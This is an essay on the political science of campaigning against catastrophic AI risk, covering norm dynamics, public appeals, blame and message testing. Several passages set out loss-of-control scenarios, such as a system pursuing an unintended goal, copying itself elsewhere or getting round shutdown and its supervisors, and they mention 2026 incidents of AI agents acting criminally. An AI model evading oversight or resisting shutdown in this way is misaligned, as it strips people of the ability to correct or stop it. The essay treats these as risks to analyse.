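# Why catastrophic AI risks are hard to build an international norm campaign around

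## What a norm campaign is, and which AI harms are at issue

A norm campaign is an organised effort to persuade people and governments in many countries to accept a new standard of conduct. Such campaigns helped to win women the vote, protect medics and the wounded in war, and ban anti-personnel landmines. Since 2023, scientists, charities, religious leaders and trade unions have tried to start one about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They fear that people could lose control of very capable AI systems or use them to kill huge numbers of people, and many of them want governments to forbid the most dangerous work in advance. The political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink found that causes spread best between countries when they concern bodily harm to innocent people and a short chain from cause to injury. This puts the AI campaigners at a disadvantage, because no AI catastrophe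 has yet injured anyone.

Scholars of international relations use "norm" to mean what actors ought to do, whereas in ordinary speech it often means only what most people do. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as states, soldiers, doctors or companies. A doctor, for example, has a much stronger duty to keep a patient's secret than a stranger who overhears it on a train. A norm need not be a law. Women's suffrage began to spread quickly around 1930 with no international treaty to support it.

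People often break norms, so behaviour alone is poor evidence of whether one exists. Finnemore and Sikkink look at whom people praise, whom they blame, and who feels obliged to offer an excuse. Their example is the United States, which kept landmines in South Korea while other countries were turning against them, and explained at length why it had to. American officials would not have needed to explain this without an emerging norm against mines.

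A norm can meet this definition and still be bad. Slaveholders and many people who owned no slaves thought slavery was appropriate, and the institution depended on that belief. Whether a norm about AI is forming is therefore a separate question from whether anyone should want it.

### Emergence, cascade, internalisation

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a successful norm into three stages: emergence, cascade and internalisation. The norm against smoking indoors illustrates them. During emergence, a few doctors and campaigners argue that nobody should have to breathe another person's smoke, and most people find them tiresome. In the cascade, some employers, airlines and governments ban indoor smoking, and others copy them so as not to look backward. By internalisation, people follow the norm without debating it. In much of the world, a diner today would not think of lighting a cigarette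 at the table. Finnemore and Sikkink mention smoking only in passing, but they suggest that the norm may have gained force once people learned that second-hand smoke harmed bystanders.

States' reasons for adopting a norm change from stage to stage. A norm emerges through campaigners' persuasion, and a government rarely acts unless its own citizens press it. In a cascade, governments begin to adopt the norm without much pressure at home, because they want to belong and to be seen as legitimate by other states, and their leaders want to be well thought of. Internalisation depends more on habit and the professions, since armies, medical schools and law schools train each new generation to take the norm for granted.

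A tipping point separates emergence from cascade. Finnemore and Sikkink report that it rarely comes before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. For women's suffrage, emergence took more than eighty years. It began with the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, an early American meeting on women's rights, and lasted until 1930, when the number of states with women's suffrage reached twenty. About forty-eight more countries followed in the next twenty years. The norm against landmines spread much faster. About sixty states supported a ban by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December.

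The one-third figure is a pattern in past cases, and Finnemore and Sikkink concede that nobody has a theory of why norms tip or a way to predict when they will. Many norms never reach a tipping point. The temperance movement against alcohol didn't, although it shared many of its organisers with the movements against slavery and for women's suffrage. The model is also based largely on campaigns that succeeded. It describes features they had, such as determined founders and an organisation to work from, but doesn't show that a campaign with both will succeed.

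Which states join also matters. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. France and Britain both made landmines, so their decision to support the ban in 1997 counted for more than that of a country with no mines to give up. A cascade does not need every critical state, and the landmine ban spread although the United States refused to join. Limits on AI may depend more on critical states. The companies that build the most advanced systems are based in a handful of countries, above all the United States and China, so a hundred other governments could adopt a limit on such systems without much reducing the danger.

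### Entrepreneurs, networks, frames and gatekeepers

A norm entrepreneur is a person, group or state that promotes a norm before most people accept it. The standard example is Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who saw the aftermath of the battle of Solferino in 1859. He helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross and bring about the first Geneva Convention, which required armies to treat medics and the wounded as neutral. Dunant had to argue against the view among commanders that captured medical staff and supplies were spoils of war. New norms nearly always compete with existing beliefs in this way. People who want limits on AI have to contend with the beliefs that scientists should be free to investigate and that a government should not let its country fall behind its rivals.

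Norm entrepreneurs seldom work alone for long. A transnational advocacy network links activists, experts, organisations and sympathetic officials in several countries who share a cause and exchange information. Most of these networks cannot force a government to do anything, but they can give it facts, embarrass it, and get journalists and ministers to listen.

Much of their work is framing, which means presenting a problem so that a particular cause, victim and remedy stand out. Finnemore and Sikkink note that opponents of female genital mutilation made little headway while people called the practice "female circumcision", a name that invited comparison with the circumcision of boys. The newer name describes the same practice but emphasises the injury.

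Gatekeepers are established organisations whose decision to take up an issue leads others to do so. Campaigns since the early 1990s have led to bans on several kinds of weapon, but at least as many comparable weapons have drawn no campaign. In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, Carpenter (2011) traced an important part of the difference to the choices of the best-connected organisations in the network, rather than to entrepreneurs or states. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, are an example. According to World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, a small group of specialists wanted these weapons banned, but other campaigners virtually ignored them until Human Rights Watch, a large and well-known organisation, took up the issue in 2012. A campaign for a ban began in London in April 2013.

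In focus groups for *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014), people who work on human security named five kinds of influence on which issues gatekeepers choose, including the qualities of the entrepreneur and the wider political situation. When they discussed particular candidate issues, though, they mostly talked about two of the five, the features of the issue itself and the relations between organisations in the network. Campaigners for an issue with no victims start at a disadvantage on features, but they can work on relations between organisations.

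### The harms at issue

Two feared harms matter most here. One is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system whose actions matter. For example, a company might give a very capable system a goal and the freedom to act through computers. The system might then pursue the goal in ways its operators did not intend, and by the time they tried to intervene, it might have copied itself elsewhere or found a way around the shutdown. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), issued by a broad American coalition, addresses this danger in several principles. It opposes designing systems that can replicate themselves, improve themselves without human direction, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction.

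The other is the use of AI to make weapons that could kill very large numbers of people. A group that wants to release a dangerous pathogen, for example, might use an AI system to get expert help it could not otherwise find. In this case the system does what its user wants, and the user intends the harm. So a norm against AI-assisted weapons would apply both to the people who seek the help and to the companies whose products supply it, while a norm against loss of control would apply mainly to the developers who build and release such systems.

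Other AI harms already have victims. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* calls on companies to test chatbots before release for their effect on suicidal thoughts and other mental illness, and to stop building products that exploit children's emotional attachment. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit and one of the signatories, claimed in the announcement that AI companies had "harmed children and ruined lives at a disturbing scale". This is a campaigner's description, but it refers to identifiable people who are alive or recently died. Job losses and the concentration of power in a few companies don't fit neatly into either group, because they are partly present and partly forecast, and need not kill anybody.

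People often call the catastrophic harms speculative. Here that means the harms are unprecedented, so people infer the danger from evidence other than past cases. Insurers can price the risk of a house fire because thousands of houses burn every year. Nobody has comparable data for loss of control, so people reason from what present systems can do, how fast they are improving, and what might follow if they became much more capable.

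None of that makes the harm improbable. Two countries have never fired nuclear weapons at each other, yet no defence ministry dismisses the possibility. But the harm isn't necessarily likely either, because each step of the argument for it is open to dispute: that systems will become capable enough, that some will act against their operators' wishes, and that the operators will then fail to stop them. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, compared AI risk to pandemics in the group's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), noting that the public had paid little attention to pandemics before COVID-19. But earlier pandemics had killed millions and epidemiologists had the records, so that neglect was easier to correct than neglect of a harm that has never happened.

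### Four public appeals

Campaigners have put their case to the world mostly through open letters and declarations. Four stand out:

- On 22 March 2023, signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted a public and verifiable pause, and a government moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed in the first year, including AI experts and industry executives, according to Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*. By August 2026 the count had crept up to 31,810.
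- On 30 May 2023 came the single sentence of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed at its release, as Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, reported. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed.
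- On 22 October 2025, more than 700 scientists, political figures and celebrities called for an end to work on AI that can outsmart humans, as reported in AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* contains the demand itself: a ban on developing superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and until the public is firmly behind it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists among the signatories Hinton, Bengio, the Republican strategist Steve Bannon, the Democratic former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who once chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The total is uncertain. The statement's own website showed 71,390 signatures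 in late July 2026, and the Future of Life Institute's main site showed 134,015 about a week later.
- On 4 March 2026 the coalition released *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, with 33 principles. They include the same conditional ban on superintelligence, an off-switch for powerful systems, protection for children, and criminal penalties for executives responsible for certain grave harms. Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, names among its supporters the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders, along with Bannon, Rice and Bengio.

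Of these demands, the six-month pause is a request for a delay, and the extinction statement ranks a problem without requiring anything of anyone in particular. The superintelligence statement comes closer to a norm in the scholars' sense, because it declares a type of conduct off limits until its conditions are met. But the boundary of that conduct is still loose. The statement describes superintelligence as significantly outperforming all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release uses "most", so a system could meet the second description but not the first. Some of the scholars Finnemore and Sikkink review argue that clear and specific norms are more likely to work.

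The signatories of all four appeals are people and organisations, not states. In the three-stage model, states adopt an international norm, so the appeals belong to the emergence stage however many signatures they gather. The same is true of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a separate 2025 appeal for international prohibitions.

Signatories of the pause letter argued that society had halted dangerous technologies before. The Future of Life Institute listed human cloning, human germline modification (changes to genes that children inherit), gain-of-function research (which can include experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous) and eugenics. The list is uneven evidence that society can restrain a technology before it does harm. Eugenics had a great many victims before it fell into disgrace. The US government paused its funding of some gain-of-function research only from 2014 to 2017.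 Human cloning is the most encouraging case for campaigners, since many countries banned it although nobody is known to have cloned a person. But few people stood to gain much from a cloned child, while companies and governments expect enormous gains from AI.

The better-known norm campaigns had evidence of existing harm from the beginning. Dunant had seen the wounded at Solferino, landmine campaigners had pictures of maimed bodies, and the suffragists were themselves denied the vote. Campaigners on AI catastrophe rely on an inference about the future, and it is an open question whether a norm can form before the harm it forbids has occurred.

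## Naming a cause and someone responsible

Campaigners for a norm have to say whose behavior should change. A campaign against torture can name the guards, the prison and the minister in charge. If people lost control of an AI system, campaigners could blame the company that built it, the government that allowed it, a foreign rival that made everyone hurry, or the system itself. Each choice leads to different demands, and blaming a foreign rival can even lead to demands for faster development.

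### Causal stories

The political scientist Deborah Stone explained why blame matters in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas*, an article in Political Science Quarterly (1989). People put up with many bad conditions because they think nobody caused them. A condition becomes a political problem, Stone argued, when someone tells a convincing story in which human action causes it and human action could stop it. She sorted these stories by whether anyone guided the action and whether anyone intended the result, which gives four kinds:

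- Accident: nobody guided the events or wanted the result, as with a hurricane.
- Intention: someone acted and meant the harm, or at least knew of it. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of companies that chose higher profits over controlling pollution.
- Inadvertence: someone acted deliberately but didn't mean the harm. For example, a town drains a marsh to build houses and floods the village downstream.
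- Mechanical cause: someone meant the harm, but a device or an obedient subordinate carried it out. A landmine fits well, because the soldier who laid it may be hundreds of miles away when it explodes.

The remedy people ask for depends on how they explain the harm. They want relief and better warnings after an accident, punishment for intended harm, and safety rules or compensation for inadvertent harm. Interest groups therefore use causal stories to persuade policymakers to adopt a specific solution, as Maricopa Community Colleges' *Establishing Causality* notes. The accused usually prefer to call the harm an accident, while their accusers try to argue that it was closer to intentional by showing that the accused knew the risk and went ahead.

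Stone's examples of accidents include machines that run amok, which is how many people imagine a loss of control. If they see it as an accident, like bad weather, they will not hold anyone to account. Campaigners therefore have to show that a company chose to build the system, knew it might be uncontrollable and released it anyway. In a story about misuse, the user intends the harm and the company enables it inadvertently.

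Keck and Sikkink made a similar distinction in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998). They found that advocacy networks do better against the deliberate acts of identifiable people than against structural causes, which are built into an economy or political system and which no one person directs. Campaigners persuaded people that the World Bank was responsible for damage from projects it paid for. They had more trouble convincing them that the International Monetary Fund was responsible for hunger, because the causal chain from its loan conditions to hunger was longer and the negotiations were secret.

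But deliberate decisions are often part of a structural problem. Poverty, land laws and timber prices all contribute to deforestation, but a campaign can still shame a bank that lends money for a road through the forest.

### Two causal chains

The story of a landmine injury needs only two links:

1. An army lays a mine.
2. Someone steps on it, and the explosion takes off their leg.

A story of AI loss of control needs more, for example:

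1. A company builds a system capable enough to get round the people who supervise it.
2. Training leaves the system with a goal that its makers did not intend.
3. The company's tests fail to reveal this.
4. The company or a customer lets the system act through computers that matter.
5. The system pursues the goal, and its operators fail to stop it.
6. The consequences kill a very large number of people.

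In the chain of causes behind a landmine injury, a mine-clearance team can usually confirm the first link, and a surgeon can confirm the second. Incidents with AI agents in 2026 made some of the middle links in the chain leading to an AI catastrophe easier to believe, but nobody has observed the whole chain.

Suppose, for illustration, that a listener gives each link an 80% chance of being true if the earlier links are true. The landmine story has two links, so its probability is 0.8², or 64%. The AI story has six, so its probability is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. The listener can therefore find every step of the AI story likely and still reasonably conclude that the story as a whole probably won't happen.

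This calculation is flawed because it covers only one route to disaster. A second company could build a dangerous system after the first had controlled its own, or thieves could steal a copy and remove its safeguards. If there were three independent routes, each with a 26% chance of disaster, the chance that at least one led to disaster would be 1 − 0.74³, or about 60%, which is almost as high as the figure for the landmine.

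In practice the routes overlap. All of them require someone to build a sufficiently capable system, so a listener who doubts that this is possible has reason to doubt every route. If the three routes share only that first step, the total falls from 60% to about 56%, and it falls further with each additional step they share. A rule that prevents a shared step blocks every route that depends on it, which is one reason to prohibit the development of superintelligence rather than write a separate rule for each way it might go wrong.

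The number of links in a causal story also depends on who tells it. A landmine story could begin with a factory, followed by an arms sale, a war, a ceasefire and a failure to clear the field, before a child walks across it. People would still believe it, because each link has happened many times. If each of the six links is 99% likely given the ones before it, the whole story is about 94% likely. Campaigners therefore gain more from good evidence for a doubtful link than from shortening the story.

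A 26% chance of catastrophe would be ample reason for precautions, since people insure their houses against fires that are far less likely. But that chance is a weaker basis for blame, because the accused can reply that they have hurt nobody and probably never will. Societies do sometimes blame people for risk alone, as when police arrest drunk drivers who have not hit anyone, but the public supported such laws only after seeing drunk drivers kill a great many people.

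### Choosing whom to accuse

Many people would share responsibility for a loss of control over an AI system. Researchers would have published the methods, chipmakers sold the hardware, and investors provided the money. A tester would have passed the system, an executive approved its release, and a customer given it passwords. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Each contributor can say that their own part was small, and often that someone else would have done it anyway. A campaign needs to identify a contributor who could have acted differently and over whom a government has authority, but it doesn't have to work out everyone's share of the guilt.

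Companies fit that description best. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, asked every country to license AI companies, with guarantees that a system is safe and controllable before they develop it and again before they release it. He also wanted liability for the companies, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Finally, he asked countries to shut out companies that could not meet basic safety requirements. This demand is useful to a campaign because a country with no AI laboratories could act on it without permission from the United States or China. A small country might lose the product, though, while companies would probably adapt to keep access to a market the size of the European Union.

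In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio likewise asked for licences like those governments require in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and for compulsory liability insurance. Compulsory insurance fits an account in which the harm is accidental, since even careful drivers must have it, but insurers would have no past losses on which to base premiums. Blaming companies also makes it possible to appeal to their employees. In October, Bengio (2026), in the newsletter *Transformer*, urged employees who put safety first to leave the leading companies.

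Malicious users are the clearest villains, and almost no government will defend them. A campaign that blames them can ask for criminal penalties and a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Such a ban could win very wide support, but it would do nothing about loss of control over AI systems.

A campaign that blames the AI system itself can ask for technical measures, such as better tests and a reliable off-switch. These may be worth having, but they don't identify a person or company that can be fined or embarrassed. Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist and co-founder of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, told The Free Press Journal (2026) that the term "killer robots" calls up a science-fiction villain, when the public should ask who authorised a machine to attack, under what constraints, and "who answers for the result". The same questions apply to civilian systems. Bengio was careful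 about this at the Security Council, where he said that AI agents had done things that would be crimes if a human had done them. Aguirre said that the companies' products were "committing crimes", which is more vivid but makes the product sound like the offender.

Blaming a rival government tends to work against restraint. An American who thinks the main danger is that China will build the most powerful system first has a reason to want American companies to hurry. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay ahead. A campaign can ask both governments to accept the same limits, but then it no longer blames only the rival.

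The race between companies and countries is a structural cause. It suggests a remedy, a treaty with inspections, which would assure anyone who stops that the others have stopped too. But every competitor can also use the race as an excuse to continue. Bengio tried to remove that excuse by calling the race "the product of choices, choices made by the companies themselves". In Keck and Sikkink's terms, he was trying to trace a structural problem to deliberate acts.

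Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, conceded much of this at the same meeting. According to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026), he denied that the companies were "locked in a race" that made it impossible to avoid rash decisions, and said that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. If that is true, a company that continues dangerous work is choosing to do so. But Bengio's argument is limited because a company can stop only its own work. If it pauses alone, it may lose customers and staff without making the world much safer. Demanding a rule that binds every company addresses this problem better than appealing to one company's conscience.

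### When the accused give the warning

Most campaigns accuse people who deny that there is a problem. But on 23 September 2026, Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned the UN Security Council about the technology their companies sell. The Council had discussed AI in 2023 and 2024 (Arab News, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the 2026 meeting was its first specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France held the Council's presidency, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting.

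Altman told the Security Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Amodei said badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and named misuse and loss of control as the two main dangers. He proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, beginning with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (dpa-AFX, *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns*, 2026). He also asked for better evaluations and common standards for testing models. Altman asked for international standards, quick reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing information about them. Both said the companies should not make the most important decisions alone.

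Campaigners can cite testimony from the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic to show that they fear a catastrophe. Opponents of smoking had to spend decades proving that cigarette companies knew what their products did. But the proposals were mild compared with the warning. Neither a ban on AI-made biological weapons nor faster incident reports would by itself prevent either company from training a more powerful model. Testing standards might, if failing a test had consequences.

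Britain, the United States and China each drew a different conclusion about who was responsible. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that the executives were saying governments could not leave it to them to prevent disaster, and that "we cannot ignore them because they are right". In effect, he used the companies' admission to make governments responsible. He promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global standards.

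The AI companies' warning did not persuade the US government, which has more power over them than any other government does. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that concerns about AI were no reason to pause its development or constrain it with new global governance. He wanted each government to build its own expertise and cooperate by sharing good practice, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

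China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders. He mainly criticised governments, accusing unnamed major powers of seeking "digital hegemony" and forcing other countries to take sides. He also recommended more open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. These would reduce dependence on American companies but make it harder to hold any one company responsible for what a model does.

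### Does the warning serve the industry?

Some critics think that AI companies warn of extinction because it is good for business. Kayser-Bril (2026) made this case in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decision-making. He compared the companies with American cigarette makers, who decided in 1953 to respond to evidence that smoking was harmful by asking for more research. Other industries later copied them. In his view, AI companies have found a different way to avoid regulation, which is to direct attention away from harms that people can already document and towards an enormous one in the future.

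Kayser-Bril's evidence comes mostly from 2023, when politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. In March, some executives, including Elon Musk, called for a pause, which he says none of them observed. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning that AI executives had signed in May, and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States. A few months later, by his account, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. He thinks it more likely that a group of executives noticed the story worked than that they had a secret plan.

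The extinction warning may have led to the weaker law, but the order of events doesn't prove it. European governments had other reasons to go easy on the industry, such as wanting successful AI companies of their own. Hinton and Bengio also signed the May statement alongside the executives, and the March letter called for a government moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. A moratorium would have been expensive for the laboratories.

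Bengio told the Security Council that he understood the suspicion of a "marketing stunt", but that many independent experts had validated the dangerous behaviour of recent AI agents. This answers part of Kayser-Bril's argument, written before the summer's incidents, that the companies' claims rested more on *Terminator* and *The Matrix* than on facts. Those incidents are evidence that developers can lose control of AI agents for a time, although a cyberattack is far less severe than extinction. A company can also profit from a true warning, so its motive is a reason to check the claim with other sources rather than to dismiss it.

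The industry doesn't have a single message either. Clément Delangue heads Hugging Face, an AI model-sharing platform that was hit by one of those attacks. He told the same meeting that "fear-based narratives" were a poor guide to decisions, and that the biggest risk was unequal distribution of powerful AI. His company benefits from open models, so he had a commercial interest of his own.

Kayser-Bril's criticism is more convincing about who gets to solve the problem. Stone observed that a causal story can give authority to whoever claims to be able to fix the problem, and Kayser-Bril accuses the AI companies of presenting themselves as the only people able to control what they make. Amodei told the Council that Anthropic believed it had the industry's best record of preventing these risks. ABC News noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had both released new models in the week since Amodei and Altman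 called for slower progress. A campaign can reduce this problem by judging each warning by the demand that comes with it. Voluntary rules leave the companies in charge, while licences and criminal liability for executives give power to regulators and courts. The industry is unlikely to have planned the demands that Bengio and Aguirre make.

### The comparison with climate change

AI might seem an easier subject for a campaign than climate change because so few companies build the most advanced systems. A regulator could list the main ones on one sheet of paper. Bengio made a political point of this when he told the Council that a small group in a handful of countries was making decisions that affect everyone. By contrast, nearly everyone contributes to global warming when they drive, heat a home or eat beef. A driver can truthfully say that giving up the car would make no measurable difference,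 and researchers have needed elaborate work to attribute damage to particular fossil fuel companies.

Some tasks are easier because only a small number of companies train the world's most capable models. Inspectors have fewer sites to visit, and a licensing system does not have to change the habits of billions of people. It is also harder for one of these companies to claim plausibly, as a single motorist might, that its own contribution is trivial.

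AI development is concentrated in a few companies, but campaigners who name one still can't point to a catastrophe it has caused. Climate campaigners, by contrast, can point to measured warming and argue about whose emissions caused it. Concentration can also strengthen the opposition, because a few very rich companies can organise more easily than a scattered industry. A government that regards them as national champions may also protect them, as the American reply at the Security Council suggests.

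The list of culprits may not stay short. If developers release capable models openly, thousands of people could modify them, and the company that trained the original might be unable to withdraw it. For loss of control, campaigners would still have only a few companies to name, as long as the most dangerous systems need resources that few companies have. The list could be longer for weapons, because an older or smaller model might be enough to help someone make one.

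## What audiences respond to when there is no victim to show

Charities usually put one child on a poster and leave out the mortality figures. They rely on the identifiable victim effect, the reported tendency to give more help to one named person than to a statistical group. Psychologists have tested the effect for more than twenty years, and it now looks much weaker than it once did. A large effect would put campaigners against AI catastrophe at a serious disadvantage, because they have no victim to show. Since 2024, researchers have also tested messages about AI directly.

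### Does a campaign need a face?

When a charity identifies a victim, it usually also gives donors details about her, and they may be responding to those details. In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) therefore tested a very weak form of identification, in which the victim had already been chosen but donors learned nothing personal about her. It is like asking for money to house a family that a charity has already chosen, rather than one it will choose next week. Small and Loewenstein reported that even this made people care more.

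*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) examines what happens when people think about the tendency to give more to a single victim than to many. As The Decision Lab's *How priming affected donation amounts by 96%* describes the design, participants in four studies earned $5 for filling in a short survey about their technology habits and could then donate some of it. Some read about a single child in need and others about large numbers of victims, and the child received more. When the researchers first taught people about this bias, they gave less to the child and no more to the statistical victims, so the lesson reduced giving overall. This result is discouraging for campaigners who have only an argument to offer.

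Later work has undermined the claim that people help more when a victim is identified. In 2016 Lee and Feeley published a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies) covering 41 effects from 22 experiments. The average correlation between identifying a victim and helping was 0.05, which means that identification accounted for a quarter of one per cent of the variation in helping. Gilad Feldman, a psychologist, pointed out in a signed peer review that the three studies best able to detect an effect had found almost none. One of them had 12,802 participants and found a correlation of 0.004.

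Feldman and his colleagues also reanalysed Lee and Feeley's data. They found signs that journals had favoured positive results, and after allowing for this they estimated the correlation at 0.002. The data were about fifteen times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, then tried to reproduce the 2007 result and could not. Identification explained none of the variation in giving, and the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval was 0.3%. This was a conceptual replication, which tests the same idea without copying every detail of the experiment, so a difference in procedure might explain the failure. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists no other attempt in its entry *Sympathy and callousness*. Feldman worked on both the reanalysis and the replication, so an attempt by another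 team would be useful. Even so, most of the evidence is now against the claim that a named victim greatly increases giving.

This weakens the political claim less than it may seem to. Keck and Sikkink based their conclusion about bodily harm on a comparison of campaigns, not on donation experiments. A victim also helps a campaign in ways unrelated to sympathy. She proves that the harm happens, and she can testify to a parliament, sue a company or give interviews to journalists.

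The experiments also compare one real hungry child, shown in a photograph, with other real hungry children, described in statistics. Campaigners on AI catastrophe have no real victims of either kind, and no experiment on charitable giving tests that situation. The failed replication suggests that they would gain little by inventing a victim, for example in a film about one fictional girl in a future disaster, if they expected only the extra sympathy that a single named person is supposed to bring.

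### Eighteen messages about AI

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, the best-known test of AI messages, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested eighteen short messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They recruited respondents through online panels and weighted the sample by age, gender, region, education and 2024 election vote. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, and those about existential risk came last.

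The survey used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each respondent answered fifteen questions. Each question showed four of the eighteen messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. A typical respondent saw each message three or four times. A message scores well if people often pick it as the most compelling and seldom as the least compelling. It scores zero if they pick it equally often as both.

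MaxDiff forces respondents to choose between messages, which is an advantage over asking them to rate each one out of ten, because many people give everything an eight. But it can only rank messages against each other. If all eighteen messages would persuade about a third of the public to sign a petition, one would still come last, and there would also be a winner if none of them could persuade anybody. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude from the experiment that the existential risk theme is ineffective. The experiment can't show that these messages fail to move people, because it had no control group that saw no message and didn't require anyone to sign anything.

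Because each theme had three messages, one bad message could also sharply lower a theme's average. Respondents strongly disliked the mental health message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", and without it the theme would have scored about zero. Better writing might also have raised the score for existential risk, though probably not by enough to overtake jobs. People aged 18 to 24 ranked existential risk fourth out of six, although the paper's abstract says it came last across all demographics.

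The four researchers work for organisations with a professional interest in public messaging. Two are at the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that tries to interest the public in AI risk, and the others are at Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They worry about catastrophic risk, so they had no obvious reason to want this result. They argue that campaigners should start with jobs and children, in the hope that anger about present harms will lead to rules that also cover catastrophic ones.

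They offer three psychological reasons for the low score:

- Mortality avoidance: people become defensive when something reminds them of their own death.
- Exponential growth bias: people underestimate how fast anything that keeps doubling will grow, so a forecast of rapid AI progress feels unrealistic.
- Self-reference: people engage more easily with information that they can connect to their own lives.

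Trippenbach and colleagues call this part of their argument inferential and acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies affect responses to AI. Some of their own results don't fit it well. If reminders of death put people off, messages about weapons of mass destruction should have done as poorly as those about extinction, but they did better. The researchers also describe intense public interest in teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, even though those stories are also about death.

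The self-reference explanation does not easily account for the results of another survey. *What's scaring people about AI*, Travis M.'s study of sixteen AI concerns, found that 55% of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, while only 2.4% worried more about themselves than about society. The top concerns were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. Few people have lived under an AI-assisted dictatorship, so a danger evidently doesn't have to be familiar from daily life to worry people. It may be enough that they can easily picture who would cause the harm and how.

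A second experiment supports the low ranking of extinction but not the rest of the order. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, published a preregistered trial that randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms and then measured their willingness to act. On an index of mobilising power, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The index is probably relative too, since the top theme scored 100, so the 14 doesn't mean 14% of readers were ready to act.

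These two studies don't show which message is best, because the top theme in Britain, the environment, was not among the six tested in America, and jobs, which won in America, came well behind it in Britain. But extinction came at the bottom in both, even though different teams ran them in different countries with different methods. That is fairly good evidence that extinction is a poor opening message for the general public, or at least that it was before the AI incidents of summer 2026.

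### Extinction stories and present harms

A message that ranks last can still do some good, but it can also do harm by crowding out other concerns. Critics such as Kayser-Bril believe talk of extinction draws attention away from harms people already suffer. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this happens to individual readers.

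They ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with opening paragraphs about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how large their impact would be.

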